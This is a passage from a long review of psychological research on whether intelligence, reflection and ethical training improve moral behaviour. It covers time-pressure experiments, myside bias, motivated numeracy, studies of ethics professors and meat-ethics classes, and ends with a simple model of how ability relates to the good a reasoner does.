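Many studies have found that people with lower cognitive ability are more prejudiced, but most of these studies asked about ethnic minorities, immigrants or gay people. Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford (2016) suspected that this choice of groups affected the result. They used a representative survey of 5,914 Americans that included a short vocabulary test as a measure of ability and asked how warmly people felt towards a much wider range of groups.

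Brandt and Crawford found about as much bias overall among people with high ability as among those with low ability, but towards different groups. People with lower scores were colder towards groups that Americans see as liberal or unconventional, and towards groups that people don't choose to join, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher scores were colder towards groups that Americans see as conservative and conventional and that people choose to join, such as Christian fundamentalists.

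The two kinds of bias may not be equally bad. Many people think it worse to dislike someone for their ethnicity than for their opinions, because nobody chooses their ethnicity and opinions can affect how a person treats others. Those who accept this argument can still count the results in favour of more able people. But the argument doesn't justify treating a particular fundamentalist unfairly. The survey can't show which respondents would do so, because it measured feelings towards whole groups.

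## Experiments on reflection and studies of biased reasoning

Reflective people differ from others in many ways, so a correlation between scores on reflection tests and conduct can't show that reflection caused the conduct. Experiments can test this more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, get one group to think more than the other about the same decision, and compare what the groups do. If reflection improves behaviour, the group that thought more should share more and cheat less.

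### How to make people think more or less

Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, reviews the usual techniques. Researchers can apply time pressure, so that people must decide within about five to ten seconds, or force a delay, for example by hiding the submit button for ten seconds. They can also impose cognitive load, which occupies the working memory that deliberate thinking needs. Participants memorise a string of digits while they decide, or listen to a series of letters and press a button whenever a letter matches the one two places earlier. Researchers also ask people to rely on emotion or on reason, or have them write about a time when following their gut feeling turned out well.

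All of these techniques have faults. A time limit can only start once people have read the rules, so they may decide while reading them. Ten seconds is also a long time for an intuition. Cognitive load can reduce deliberation but never increase it, and people who are asked to use their intuition may guess what the researcher hopes to see.

A deadline can also change what people know when they decide. *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* reports an experiment in which participants in a dictator game looked up an average of 2.2 pieces of information when they had about two seconds, and 1.4 when they had about one. A participant who acts selfishly under the shorter deadline may not have looked at what the other person stood to get.

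### The claim that people are intuitively generous

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published ten studies of cooperation under the title *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*. Most used the one-shot public goods game, in which a player earns the most by contributing nothing. According to Horowitz and Michalaki's *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, people who decided quickly contributed more than those who decided slowly. In later experiments, people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least ten seconds, and people who had written in praise of intuition contributed more than those who had written in praise of careful thought.

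Rand and his colleagues explain these results with the social heuristics hypothesis. In everyday life people usually meet again, so cooperation benefits them and becomes a habit. They carry the habit into a laboratory game with strangers, where it does not benefit them, and those who stop to think notice this and keep their money. If the hypothesis is right, reflection makes people less generous whenever they would get nothing in return.

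Twenty-one research teams then repeated one of the ten studies, following a plan they had published in advance. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) report the combined result in *Registered Replication Report*. The table shows how many percentage points more of their money people contributed under time pressure than after a forced delay.

| Who was counted | Original study | Replication |
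|---|---|---|
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |

The replication's results therefore support the original claim in the first row but contradict it in the second. The rows differ so much because 65.9% of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the delay group answered too early.

### How leaving people out can create an effect

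Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but dropping people afterwards can make them differ. Suppose a third of people naturally decide fast and contribute 60% of their money, the other two thirds decide slowly and contribute 45%, and the deadline has no effect on anyone. Both groups then contribute 50% on average. If the researchers drop everyone who missed the deadline, only the fast deciders remain in the time-pressure group, and its average rises to 60%. The delay group still contains both kinds of people and stays at 50%. The exclusions alone produce a ten-point gap, about what the replication found.

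Fast deciders might well contribute more for reasons unrelated to intuition. D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, point out that decision times also depend on how difficult a choice is and how strongly a person prefers one option. Someone who is sure they want to contribute will answer faster than someone who is torn.

Counting everyone also has a drawback, because a real effect will look smaller than it is if most people ignore the deadline. But this can't easily reconcile the results with the original claim. If the deadline had raised contributions by 10.4 points among the 34% who met it and done nothing to the rest, the average for everyone would have been about 3.5 points higher under time pressure, but it was slightly lower. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the two rows together are consistent with selection bias and no causal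 effect of time pressure.

### What the pooled experiments show

Rand pooled 51 experiments in 2016 and found that prompting people to use their intuition raised cooperation by about 6 percentage points, or about 4 when he included every participant. A later analysis added many newer experiments, including the 21 replications, for a total of 82. With every participant included, the average effect fell to 2.2 points. Individual contributions in these games have an SD of around 40 points, so the effect is about 0.05 SD, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.03.

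Even that small average depended on six experiments in which researchers told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, which raised cooperation by about 15 points. In the other 76 experiments the effect was 1 point, which was not statistically significant, and for time pressure alone it was 0.6 points. Participants may have taken an instruction to follow their heart as a request to be nice, and "use your brain" as advice to look after themselves. If so, the six experiments show that people do what they think a researcher wants. A true effect of 1 point remains possible, but an experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

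Dictator game experiments show no clearer pattern. *Altruism, fast and slow?* pooled 60 experiments and found that encouraging intuition made people more selfish in 57% and more generous in 43%. The effect was not statistically significant in 78% of the experiments, and the overall effect size was −0.015. Rand, Brescoll and colleagues had earlier reported that intuition increased giving among women but not men, and suggested that women learn to be generous by default because others punish selfishness more in women. Later pooled data instead showed less giving among men who relied on intuition and no clear change among women.

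A newer meta-analysis, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), covers cooperation, altruism, truth-telling, reciprocity and moral judgement. Capraro concludes that intuition favours habits related to self-preservation. People acting on intuition avoid being harmed, dislike ending up with less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so puts them at risk. On this account, intuition is neither generous nor selfish in general. The account draws on many tasks and techniques, so it depends on those techniques having worked. For the sacrificial dilemmas, Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, found no significant overall effect of such techniques on people's judgements.

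Deliberation may matter more when people enforce a norm than when they follow one. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* describes an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment in which a distracting task made people less likely to pay to punish a partner for defecting, though it did not reduce spiteful or hypocritical punishment. But in the network games of *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games*, people chose to punish 6.3% of the time under time pressure and 6.5% without it.

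### Whether reflection affects people differently

An average near zero could hide opposite effects in different people. Reflection may make people whose first impulse is generous more selfish, and people whose first impulse is selfish more generous. In 2021, Pancotto and Righi looked for such a pattern by grouping participants according to how they played a guessing game that rewards anticipating other players' reasoning. Higher CRT scores went with more sharing among naive players and less sharing among strategic players.

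D'Ecclesiis and colleagues followed this up with a study of 652 people. Each chose one of three ways to divide 96 points among four anonymous players. The most selfish division gave the chooser 30 points and the two poorest players 9 and 6. The most equal division gave the chooser 24 and the same two players 18 and 12. The researchers timed each decision and used a questionnaire to measure perspective taking, the habit of seeing things from another person's point of view.

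People who scored high on perspective taking were somewhat less generous when they took longer to decide. Low scorers were slightly more generous when they took longer, but this association was not distinguishable from zero. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suggest that people who readily imagine others' situations consider other people immediately, and that further thought draws their attention to the cost of being generous. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Participants chose how long to take, so the study cannot show that deliberating longer changed their generosity. The pattern also reversed when the researchers replaced perspective taking with empathic concern (how much people feel for others in trouble). The stakes were small too, since the most generous choice cost only 18 cents more than the most selfish one.

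Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) did not show the pattern found for decision time. The general tendency to catch one's own errors in puzzles may therefore have little to do with how long a person thinks about a particular stranger, although psychologists call both reflection.

### Whether lying is intuitive

Psychologists have also asked whether people are honest by default and need effort to lie, or are tempted by default and need effort to stay honest. A well-known experiment by Shaul Shalvi and colleagues (2012) supported the second view. People who had to report a private die roll within seconds claimed higher numbers than people who could take their time. But the experiment had only 72 participants. When Ine Van der Cruyssen and colleagues repeated it in 2020 with 428 people and again with 297, time pressure made no significant difference to cheating in either sample.

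In *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2019) pooled the available experiments, including 73 comparisons of the share of people who lied, with 12,711 participants in all. The effect of intuition depended on who the lie harmed. When the loser was abstract, such as a research budget, encouraging intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46%, so if 30% of people would lie after reflection, about 39% would lie on intuition. When the loser was a concrete person, such as another participant, intuition made no significant difference. Köbis and colleagues suggested that when a lie has a concrete victim, reluctance to hurt someone cancels the temptation to lie.

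This finding is the best evidence that reflection improves conduct. If it holds, reflection matters most when the harm is hard to picture, as with tax evasion and padded expense claims. But many of the pooled experiments used priming or ego depletion, which tries to exhaust people's self-control with a tiring task before they decide. Both methods have a poor replication record. Relatively few of the experiments involved a concrete victim, and journals may have preferred positive results.

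Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the idea directly in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*. They had 764 Chinese participants roll three dice on their phones and report the first, and paid them one yuan for each point reported. The program never showed a six on the first roll, so everyone could earn more by lying. It also recorded the true number, so the researchers could tell who lied. Half the participants had a time limit of 13 seconds, and half believed they were sharing a fixed seven yuan with another player, who would lose whatever they gained.

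| | Cheated under time pressure | Cheated without time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Another player lost money | 31% | 29% |
| No other player lost money | 23% | 20% |

Time pressure had no significant effect in either row. Participants also cheated more when cheating hurt another player, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Dividing a fixed sum may have made the other player look like a rival, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and could be due to chance.

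The deadline may have been too lenient to test the theory well. People with a deadline took 10.4 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for the others, and the two groups reported feeling similar amounts of pressure. The analysis also left out a third of the people recruited, mostly because they had not finished or had missing data. If slow deciders were more likely to drop out under time pressure, this study would have the same exclusion problem as the cooperation experiments.

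Overall, the experiments give little support to the idea that a few extra seconds of thought makes people behave better or worse. They provide less evidence about longer reflection, such as a week spent deciding whether to report a colleague. More thought also may not improve the behaviour of someone who is looking for reasons to do what they already want.

### Myside bias

Myside bias can lead people to use reflection to look for excuses. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed the research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* and found that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence.

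In one of their experiments, American students read that a particular car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Some read that the car was German and decided whether the United States should ban it. Others read that it was American, a Ford Explorer, and decided whether Germany should ban it. About 78% thought the United States should ban the German car, but only 51% thought Germany should ban the American one. The facts were the same, so the difference measures how much the students favoured their own country. Students with higher SAT scores favoured it as much as those with lower scores.

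In an earlier study of nearly 1,500 students, Stanovich and West asked them to judge factual claims related to their own lives. Smokers, for example, judged a claim about the dangers of second-hand smoke. The students tended to believe what suited them, and cognitive ability again made very little difference to this tendency.

David Perkins and colleagues found in the 1980s and 1990s that people with higher IQs produced more arguments for their own side of a public issue, but not more for the other side. They were able to think of opposing arguments but did so only when prompted, which fits Stanovich's distinction between the algorithmic mind and the reflective mind. More intelligent people are also better at setting their own opinions aside when researchers tell them to.

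The link with intelligence could also be weak because a single measure of bias, like a single act of cheating, is hard for any test to predict. Toplak and Stanovich found that people who were biased on one issue were not especially likely to be biased on another. Myside bias may depend mostly on how strongly someone holds a particular belief, so people with few strong convictions might look fair-minded because they have little at stake.

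Bias of this kind can affect conduct as well as opinions. In an experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of students negotiated the settlement of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, and both lost money if they failed to agree. Pairs failed to agree 28% of the time when they knew which side they were on before reading the case, compared with 6% when they learned their side only afterwards. Students in the first group read the same evidence with their own interests in mind, and each side sincerely came to think a different sum was fair. Good intentions don't help much, because people who believe they are asking for a fair amount see no reason to ask for less.

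### Motivated numeracy

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed that ability can make biased reasoning worse. He and his colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* with 1,111 American adults, who first took a numeracy test. Some then saw the results of a fictional skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
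| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without the last column. A larger share of patients improved without the cream than with it, but most participants got this wrong. The cream looks effective at a glance because 223 is the largest number in the table. For other participants, the researchers swapped the headings so that the same numbers favoured the cream.

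The remaining participants saw the same numbers with different labels. The rows were cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. Again there were two versions, one in which the ban reduced crime and one in which it increased it.

More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem whichever answer was correct. On the gun ban problem, their numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. People whose politics fitted the correct answer were more likely to find it than those whose politics did not, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy.

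Kahan's explanation is that everyone starts with the quick, wrong reading. People who like what it implies stop there, while those who dislike it look for a mistake, which numerate people are more likely to find. If so, clever people reason well but selectively. That would be worrying for moral conduct, because a person deciding whether to break a promise stands to gain from one of the answers.

Later research has given Kahan's result little support. In *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*, Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,015 Swedes similar tables about refugees and crime. Nationally minded people were 18 percentage points more likely than globally minded people to read the table correctly when it linked refugees to more crime, and 20 points less likely when it linked them to less. But people with higher numerical ability showed less of this bias.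 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large representative sample in the United States and found the result given in their title, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*.

Researchers also dispute what Kahan's experiment measured. A person who has read a lot of evidence that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to double-check a table that suggests otherwise. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) tried to separate the effect of people's political identity from the effect of what they already believed about the facts. Political identity affected how people judged new evidence, but this effect was no larger among more able people. Earlier beliefs did have more influence among more able people, which may be reasonable if those beliefs rest on good evidence.

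The evidence therefore supports Stanovich's claim better than Kahan's. Higher ability gives people little protection against reasoning in their own favour, but it probably doesn't make them more prone to it.

### Open-minded and wise reasoning

If cognitive ability offers little protection against biased reasoning, a habit of questioning one's own views might offer more. Actively open-minded thinking, a term from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and give it due weight. Questionnaires measure it by how far people agree, for example, that one should consider evidence against one's beliefs. Scores usually correlate with cognitive ability at around 0.2 to 0.4, so the two overlap but are clearly different.

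In 1997, Stanovich and West asked students to rate the quality of arguments about political issues while ignoring whether they agreed with the conclusions. Open-minded students did this better, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. But in the later study of smokers and other groups, in which nobody told participants to be impartial, thinking dispositions predicted myside bias hardly any better than ability did. Open-mindedness, like intelligence, seems to help people be fair mainly when they are trying to be. People may also endorse open-mindedness in general without noticing when they fail to practise it.

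Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, measures how wisely people reason about conflicts, which is closer to everyday moral life. He asks people to think aloud about a conflict, such as one between two friends or two ethnic groups, and trained raters score what they say. Wise reasoning, as he defines it, includes admitting the limits of one's knowledge, recognising that circumstances may change, considering other people's views and looking for a compromise. It tends to correlate only weakly with intelligence. In *A Route to Well-Being* (2013), he and his colleagues reported that among 241 Americans, wiser reasoners had better relationships and were more satisfied with their lives, whereas intelligence predicted neither.

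Wise reasoning also varies a great deal within the same person. Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) asked people in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Participants reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem than about their own. Those who considered their own problem from an outsider's point of view, asking "why does she feel this way?" instead of "why do I feel this way?", reasoned about as wisely as those considering a friend's. So people can often reason better than they do, but their own involvement hinders them, as it did the students in the lawsuit experiment.

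*Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* (Grossmann and colleagues, 2017) linked wise reasoning to behaviour in a public goods game. Most people contributed less when they took longer to decide, but people who reasoned more wisely kept contributing. The finding is appealing because it suggests that whether reflection helps depends on its content and not only its length, but it needs independent confirmation. It builds on the association between quick decisions and generosity, which the replications have made much harder to interpret. Raters who reward compromise and attention to others may also be scoring kindness as wisdom. If so, kind people would both score as wiser and contribute more, even if their reasoning didn't cause them to contribute.

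### Reflection and ability as predictors of conduct

In theory, reflection should predict conduct better than ability does, because IQ tests don't measure people's goals or their habit of questioning themselves. So far, however, the evidence that ability predicts conduct is stronger, partly because researchers have measured ability far more often. The Jerusalem die-roll study measured both, and its result for ability was more secure. But the CRT is a poor test of the theory, since it does not measure whether people question their own motives.

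Open-mindedness and wise reasoning are better candidates for predicting moral behaviour, but the evidence on them mostly concerns opinions, relationships and imagined conflicts. A fair comparison would measure IQ, open-mindedness and wise reasoning in the same large group, then record years later who had given to charity, cheated on their taxes or been convicted. The Swedish registers come closest, but the army's tests did not measure reflection. The experiments are also limited because they vary thinking time by seconds and stakes by cents, whereas people have weeks to think about the moral decisions that matter most, such as whether to look after an ailing parent or expose an employer's fraud, and have strong reasons to prefer one of the answers.

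## The conduct of ethics professors and the effect of ethics teaching

Ethics professors think about moral questions throughout their careers, while most experiments give participants only a few seconds. They also train others to spot weak arguments and inconsistent principles. If moral reasoning improves conduct, the improvement should be easier to see in ethicists than in almost anyone else. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have tested this by comparing ethicists with other professors.

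The comparison assumes that ethicists reflect more than their colleagues on moral questions, including those in their own lives, and that the two groups are alike in everything else that affects conduct. Philosophers in other fields are the closest match because they have the same training in argument.

### Library books, conferences and elections

People tend to flatter themselves when asked about their behaviour, so the first studies relied on records and observation. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) describes a search of the catalogues of 32 leading academic libraries for philosophy books so obscure that mainly specialists would borrow them. Of the ethics books off the shelf, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the other philosophy books. The catalogues don't show who had the books, so graduate students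 may have taken many of them.

At meetings of the American Philosophical Association, observers recorded how often people talked during presentations, let doors slam and left rubbish behind. Audiences in ethics sessions were about as courteous as the rest. At environmental ethics sessions, 3% of people left rubbish, compared with 12% elsewhere, but that 3% was only two people out of 67. The association had no way of enforcing its registration fee, and 74% of speakers and other participants in ethics sessions paid it, compared with 76% in other sessions.

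Voting records from five states showed that ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments voted about 1.1 times a year. Political scientists voted 10% to 15% more often. The researchers also sent professors 3,109 emails that appeared to come from undergraduates. Ethicists answered 62% of them, other philosophers 59% and professors in other fields 58%, differences that could easily be due to chance.

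*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combined 17 such measures, including some from the survey described below. When each measure was given equal weight, ethicists did the less moral thing 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. When all the observations were merged instead, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. This is a precise average of a rather odd mix of acts, with abandoned coffee cups counting as much as charitable giving. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they did not examine, for example, whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or are better at resisting a false ideology.

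### What ethicists think about meat and what they eat

The most detailed comparison is a 2009 survey, which Schwitzgebel and Rust published as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). An earlier manuscript, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), gives the full figures. Replies came from 198 ethicists (59% of those contacted), 208 other philosophers (63%) and 167 professors in other departments (53%). They used a nine-point scale to rate how good or bad various acts were, then reported their own behaviour. The questions covered voting, phoning one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails, giving to charity, paying dues to an academic society and answering surveys honestly.

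| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Do not think a typical professor should give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Average share of income given to charity in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

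The question about the last evening meal is probably more reliable than the one about eating habits. Among people who claimed to eat meat only once a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal, but if their claims were accurate, the figure would have been at most 14%, or one evening in seven.

Ethicists held stricter views about meat and charity than the comparison groups, but they did not behave significantly better than both groups on any issue. According to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019), Schwitzgebel calls this "cheeseburger ethics", after an imaginary professor who argues for vegetarianism and then goes to the cafeteria for a burger.

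Ethicists seem to follow their opinions about meat roughly as much as other professors do, which is not very much, but the figures make them look more hypocritical than they are. Across all three groups, 27% of the professors who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of the rest, a gap of 20 points. Ethicists were 41 points more likely than professors in other departments to think it bad. If opinions are linked to eating in the same way in every group, ethicists should have been about 8 points less likely to have eaten meat (0.41 × 20). The survey found that difference, but with groups this small it was not statistically significant.

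Across the survey as a whole, the average correlation between moral opinions and behaviour was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors. These differences could easily be due to chance. Ethicists were the most consistent group on voting and the least consistent on charity.

Some of the answers that the researchers could check were too flattering. About half the professors said they replied to every student email. Of the 122 who said so and had received all three test emails, only 31% had answered all three. Some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean one whose name they recognised. Ethicists were no more accurate about themselves than other philosophers.

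Schwitzgebel and Rust carried out or led all of this early research, so independent confirmation mattered. Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They also found no general sign that ethicists behaved better. But they did not find that ethicists held stricter views in general, and on some issues ethicists were more lenient. Vegetarianism was an exception, because ethicists both condemned eating meat more strongly and reported eating less of it.

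### Teaching students about the ethics of meat

Comparisons between professors can't show how moral reasoning affects people, because people choose whether to become ethicists. Researchers can assign students to different lessons, but until recently they had rarely measured what the students did afterwards. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities. These studies suggested no overall effect, but Schwitzgebel thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

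Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, ran a much larger test with 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some students read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute video on the subject. The others did the same with material on charity. Singer, a philosopher well known for defending vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

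About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had discussed charity. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made on campus with their ID cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most snacks and drinks. Before the lesson, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, this fell to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

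A fall of seven points means about one in eight of the purchases that would have contained meat no longer did. Few students, if any, gave up meat altogether. Among the 38 frequent customers who bought the least meat after the lesson, the researchers could identify only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had bought no meat before the lesson either. The effect showed no sign of fading, with meat in 47% of purchases during the first two weeks after the lesson and 45% over the whole period after it. But most of the students had their lesson in November or early December, and the purchase records ended on 29 December, so the records can't show whether the change lasted beyond several weeks.

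This result warrants caution. The researchers originally planned to measure behaviour with $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and these showed no effect. In each group, 10% of the students who used a voucher bought a meal without meat. Students used only a third of the vouchers, though, so a difference of up to about six percentage points remains possible. The purchase records became available later, and the researchers had not registered in advance a plan for analysing them. They also could not assign students to groups entirely at random, especially in the autumn. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out an unknown confounder.

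Later evidence makes it less likely that the result was a fluke. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) had 730 students in three other classes read and discuss the same article, and showed half of them a video with footage of factory farms. Faunalytics, which provides research to animal advocates, reports that the students came to think worse of factory farming, pledged to eat more plant-based food and bought less meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Jalil and colleagues in which students bought less meat after exposure to material on the subject.

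It is less clear that the arguments caused the change. In the 2020 experiment, students' agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated only weakly (−0.13) with how much meat they bought. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Schwitzgebel suspects that this kind of social influence mattered most, followed by the emotional effect of the video, and then rational argument. Cokelet and Singer think reason may have played a bigger part.

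The lesson on charity also shows that a moral argument can backfire. Its students read an article by Singer arguing that people should not spend money on luxuries when it could save lives. Afterwards they were less inclined than the other group to say they would avoid expensive luxuries. They may have resented the argument, or it may have made them realise how much they would have to give up. The researchers did not track the students' donations.

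### Why teaching might change students but not professors

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A survey with about 190 people in each group would detect a seven-point difference in meat-eating only about three times in ten. If ethicists ate less meat than other philosophers by the same margin as the lesson reduced students' purchases, the American survey would probably have missed it.

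If professors really are unaffected, age may be part of the reason. Schwitzgebel and colleagues mention the philosopher Eddy Nahmias's suggestion that professors are settled in their ways. Any moral change that philosophy produces may have happened while they were students. Many of their colleagues in other departments probably took a philosophy class too, in which case both groups would already have had most of the benefit.

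Another explanation is that people mostly try to be about as good as their peers. Suppose an ethicist becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong. Her colleagues eat meat too, so she is no worse compared with them than she was before, and if that is all she wants, she has no reason to change. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that ethicists who conform in this way would behave like their peers however much their opinions changed. A student who learns that her teaching assistant and several classmates avoid meat, however, may revise her idea of what is normal.

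This explanation fits well with the combination of strict opinions and average behaviour. It would also fit the German-speaking ethicists if vegetarianism had become common among their peers, though that is a guess. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by telling some ethicists that their colleagues give more to charity than they had assumed, then seeing whether they give more themselves.

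### Excuses, narrow expertise and the permissible

Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist behind moral foundations theory, thinks the studies of ethicists support his view that people mostly use moral reasoning to justify judgements they have already reached by intuition. He compares reason to a lawyer who argues for whatever the client wants. On this view, ethicists would be unusually good at justifying their intuitions, and their skill in argument would do little to protect them from myside bias. Rust and Schwitzgebel cite evidence that philosophers, perhaps especially those with doctorates in ethics, tend to adopt principles that justify judgements they have already made.

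But people who reason only to excuse themselves should end up with convenient opinions, and many ethicists who eat meat have instead concluded that eating it is wrong. The evidence on voting fits Haidt's view better. Ethicists vote as often as other professors, but those who vote more also think voting matters more, as one would expect if they adjusted their principles to suit their habits.

Reasoning might also improve behaviour on some occasions and produce excuses on others. One professor might think carefully about whether she has a duty to vote in a minor local election, and then vote, while another works out a justification for keeping a library book. If these effects cancelled out, professors' average behaviour would look ordinary even though reasoning had changed what both of them did.

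Ethicists may also specialise in questions that have little to do with the everyday conduct being measured. Someone who has spent twenty years on trolley problems has had little professional reason to think about unanswered emails. Rust and Schwitzgebel suggest that reflection may improve conduct only on the practical questions an ethicist has studied closely. Audiences at environmental ethics sessions left less litter, which fits this idea, as does the vegetarianism among German-speaking ethicists. But people who already care about litter may be more likely to choose environmental ethics.

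Much everyday moral thought is about what a person can get away with in good conscience. Rust and Schwitzgebel give the example of someone who sits on the couch while their spouse does the dishes, knowing it would be better to help but wondering whether it is acceptable not to. Careful reasoning may show that not helping is acceptable about as often as it shows that it isn't. Ethicists would then do fewer things that are actually wrong without doing more good overall, and a count of good deeds would not show the difference.

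Some people reply that none of this should embarrass ethicists, because their job is to defend moral norms and they have no special duty to live by them. *The moral behavior of ethicists and the role of the philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) discusses this view. It may answer a charge of professional misconduct, but it doesn't explain why people who are convinced that something is wrong go on doing it.

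### What a comparison between professors leaves out

The professors in the comparison groups are also intelligent, highly educated and reason for a living. They face moral questions too, and a chemist who has never read Kant may still think hard about whether to move her father into a care home. The studies of ethicists therefore compare people who reflect a great deal on morality with people who reflect on it somewhat less, and provide almost no evidence about people who rarely do. They also provide almost no evidence about whether intelligence is related to conduct, since everyone in the sample is likely to score well above average.

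Ethicists may also have differed from other professors before they studied ethics. Rust and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people may be drawn to ethics because their moral intuitions are weaker than other people's, and they want to work out by argument what others feel. Such people might have behaved worse than average without philosophy, and reflection might have brought them up to the level of their colleagues. Following students from before they chose a field would help to test this, but the existing studies compare professors who made that choice long ago.

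The voting records give a hint of how much professors in general may differ from everyone else. Among survey respondents found in state voting records, 96% voted in the 2008 presidential election, compared with 62% of eligible Americans. The 96% excludes professors who never registered, and professors are also older and better paid than most voters. Still, the 34-point gap is far larger than any difference in voting that the researchers found between ethicists and their colleagues.

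## What differences among humans can show about a fully capable reasoner

The professors in those studies cover only a small part of the human range of ability, which may itself be a small part of the possible range. A fully capable reasoner is a hypothetical agent that makes no reasoning errors and overlooks no relevant consideration, and no human comes close to being one. Predicting how such an agent would behave from the evidence on crime, charity or cheating therefore means extrapolating far beyond the people studied.

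### Why the human trend can't simply be extended

In the Swedish donation registers, about 17% of men gave to charity, and the share rose by 7.1 percentage points for each SD of ability. If that linear trend continued, the share would reach 100% at an IQ of 275 and then exceed it, which is impossible. A curve that levels off would avoid this problem, but many different curves fit the data between 70 and 130 and diverge above that range. IQ also only ranks people, so the scale ends at the highest-ranked person. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, that person would have an IQ of about 195 in a population of eight billion.

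The people in these studies differ in ability, but they also have a great deal in common. Nearly all of them can feel pain and fear, and most love their children and feel ashamed when someone catches them cheating. Adults looked after them and taught them rules, and they still need other people for food, work and company. Because these things hardly vary within the samples, the correlations can't show how much good conduct depends on them. They also give no reason to expect the same link between ability and conduct in a reasoner that lacks these things. Comparing brothers controls for differences between families, but it doesn't solve this problem, because all human families have these things in common.

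Punishment and reputation matter too. The more intelligent students at Warwick cooperated when future rounds made it worthwhile and mostly stopped otherwise. A reasoner that needed nothing from anyone, and that nobody could punish, would have no such incentive to cooperate.

### If ability only amplifies concern

Intelligence could predict good behaviour without affecting anyone's motives. In a simple model, the good a person does is A × w, where A is their ability to achieve what they want and w is their concern for others, which is negative if they want others to suffer. A doctor and a neighbour may care equally about an injured cyclist, but the doctor can do more for him.

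Suppose that A and w are independent, so that knowing how able people are gives no clue to how much they care. (The orthogonality thesis, which the next section discusses, claims only that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible.) The covariance between ability and good done, which always has the same sign as their correlation, is then:

Cov(A, Aw) = E[A²w] − E[A] × E[Aw]

= E[A²] × E[w] − E[A]² × E[w]

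= E[w] × Var(A)

E stands for the average across the population, and Var(A) is the variance of ability. The second line relies on independence, which makes the average of a product equal to the product of the averages. Since a variance can't be negative, the sign of the result depends on E[w], the average concern in the population. If people wish each other well on average, the more able ones will do more good. In a terrorist group whose members want to kill, the more able ones will do more harm, so the correlation will be negative.

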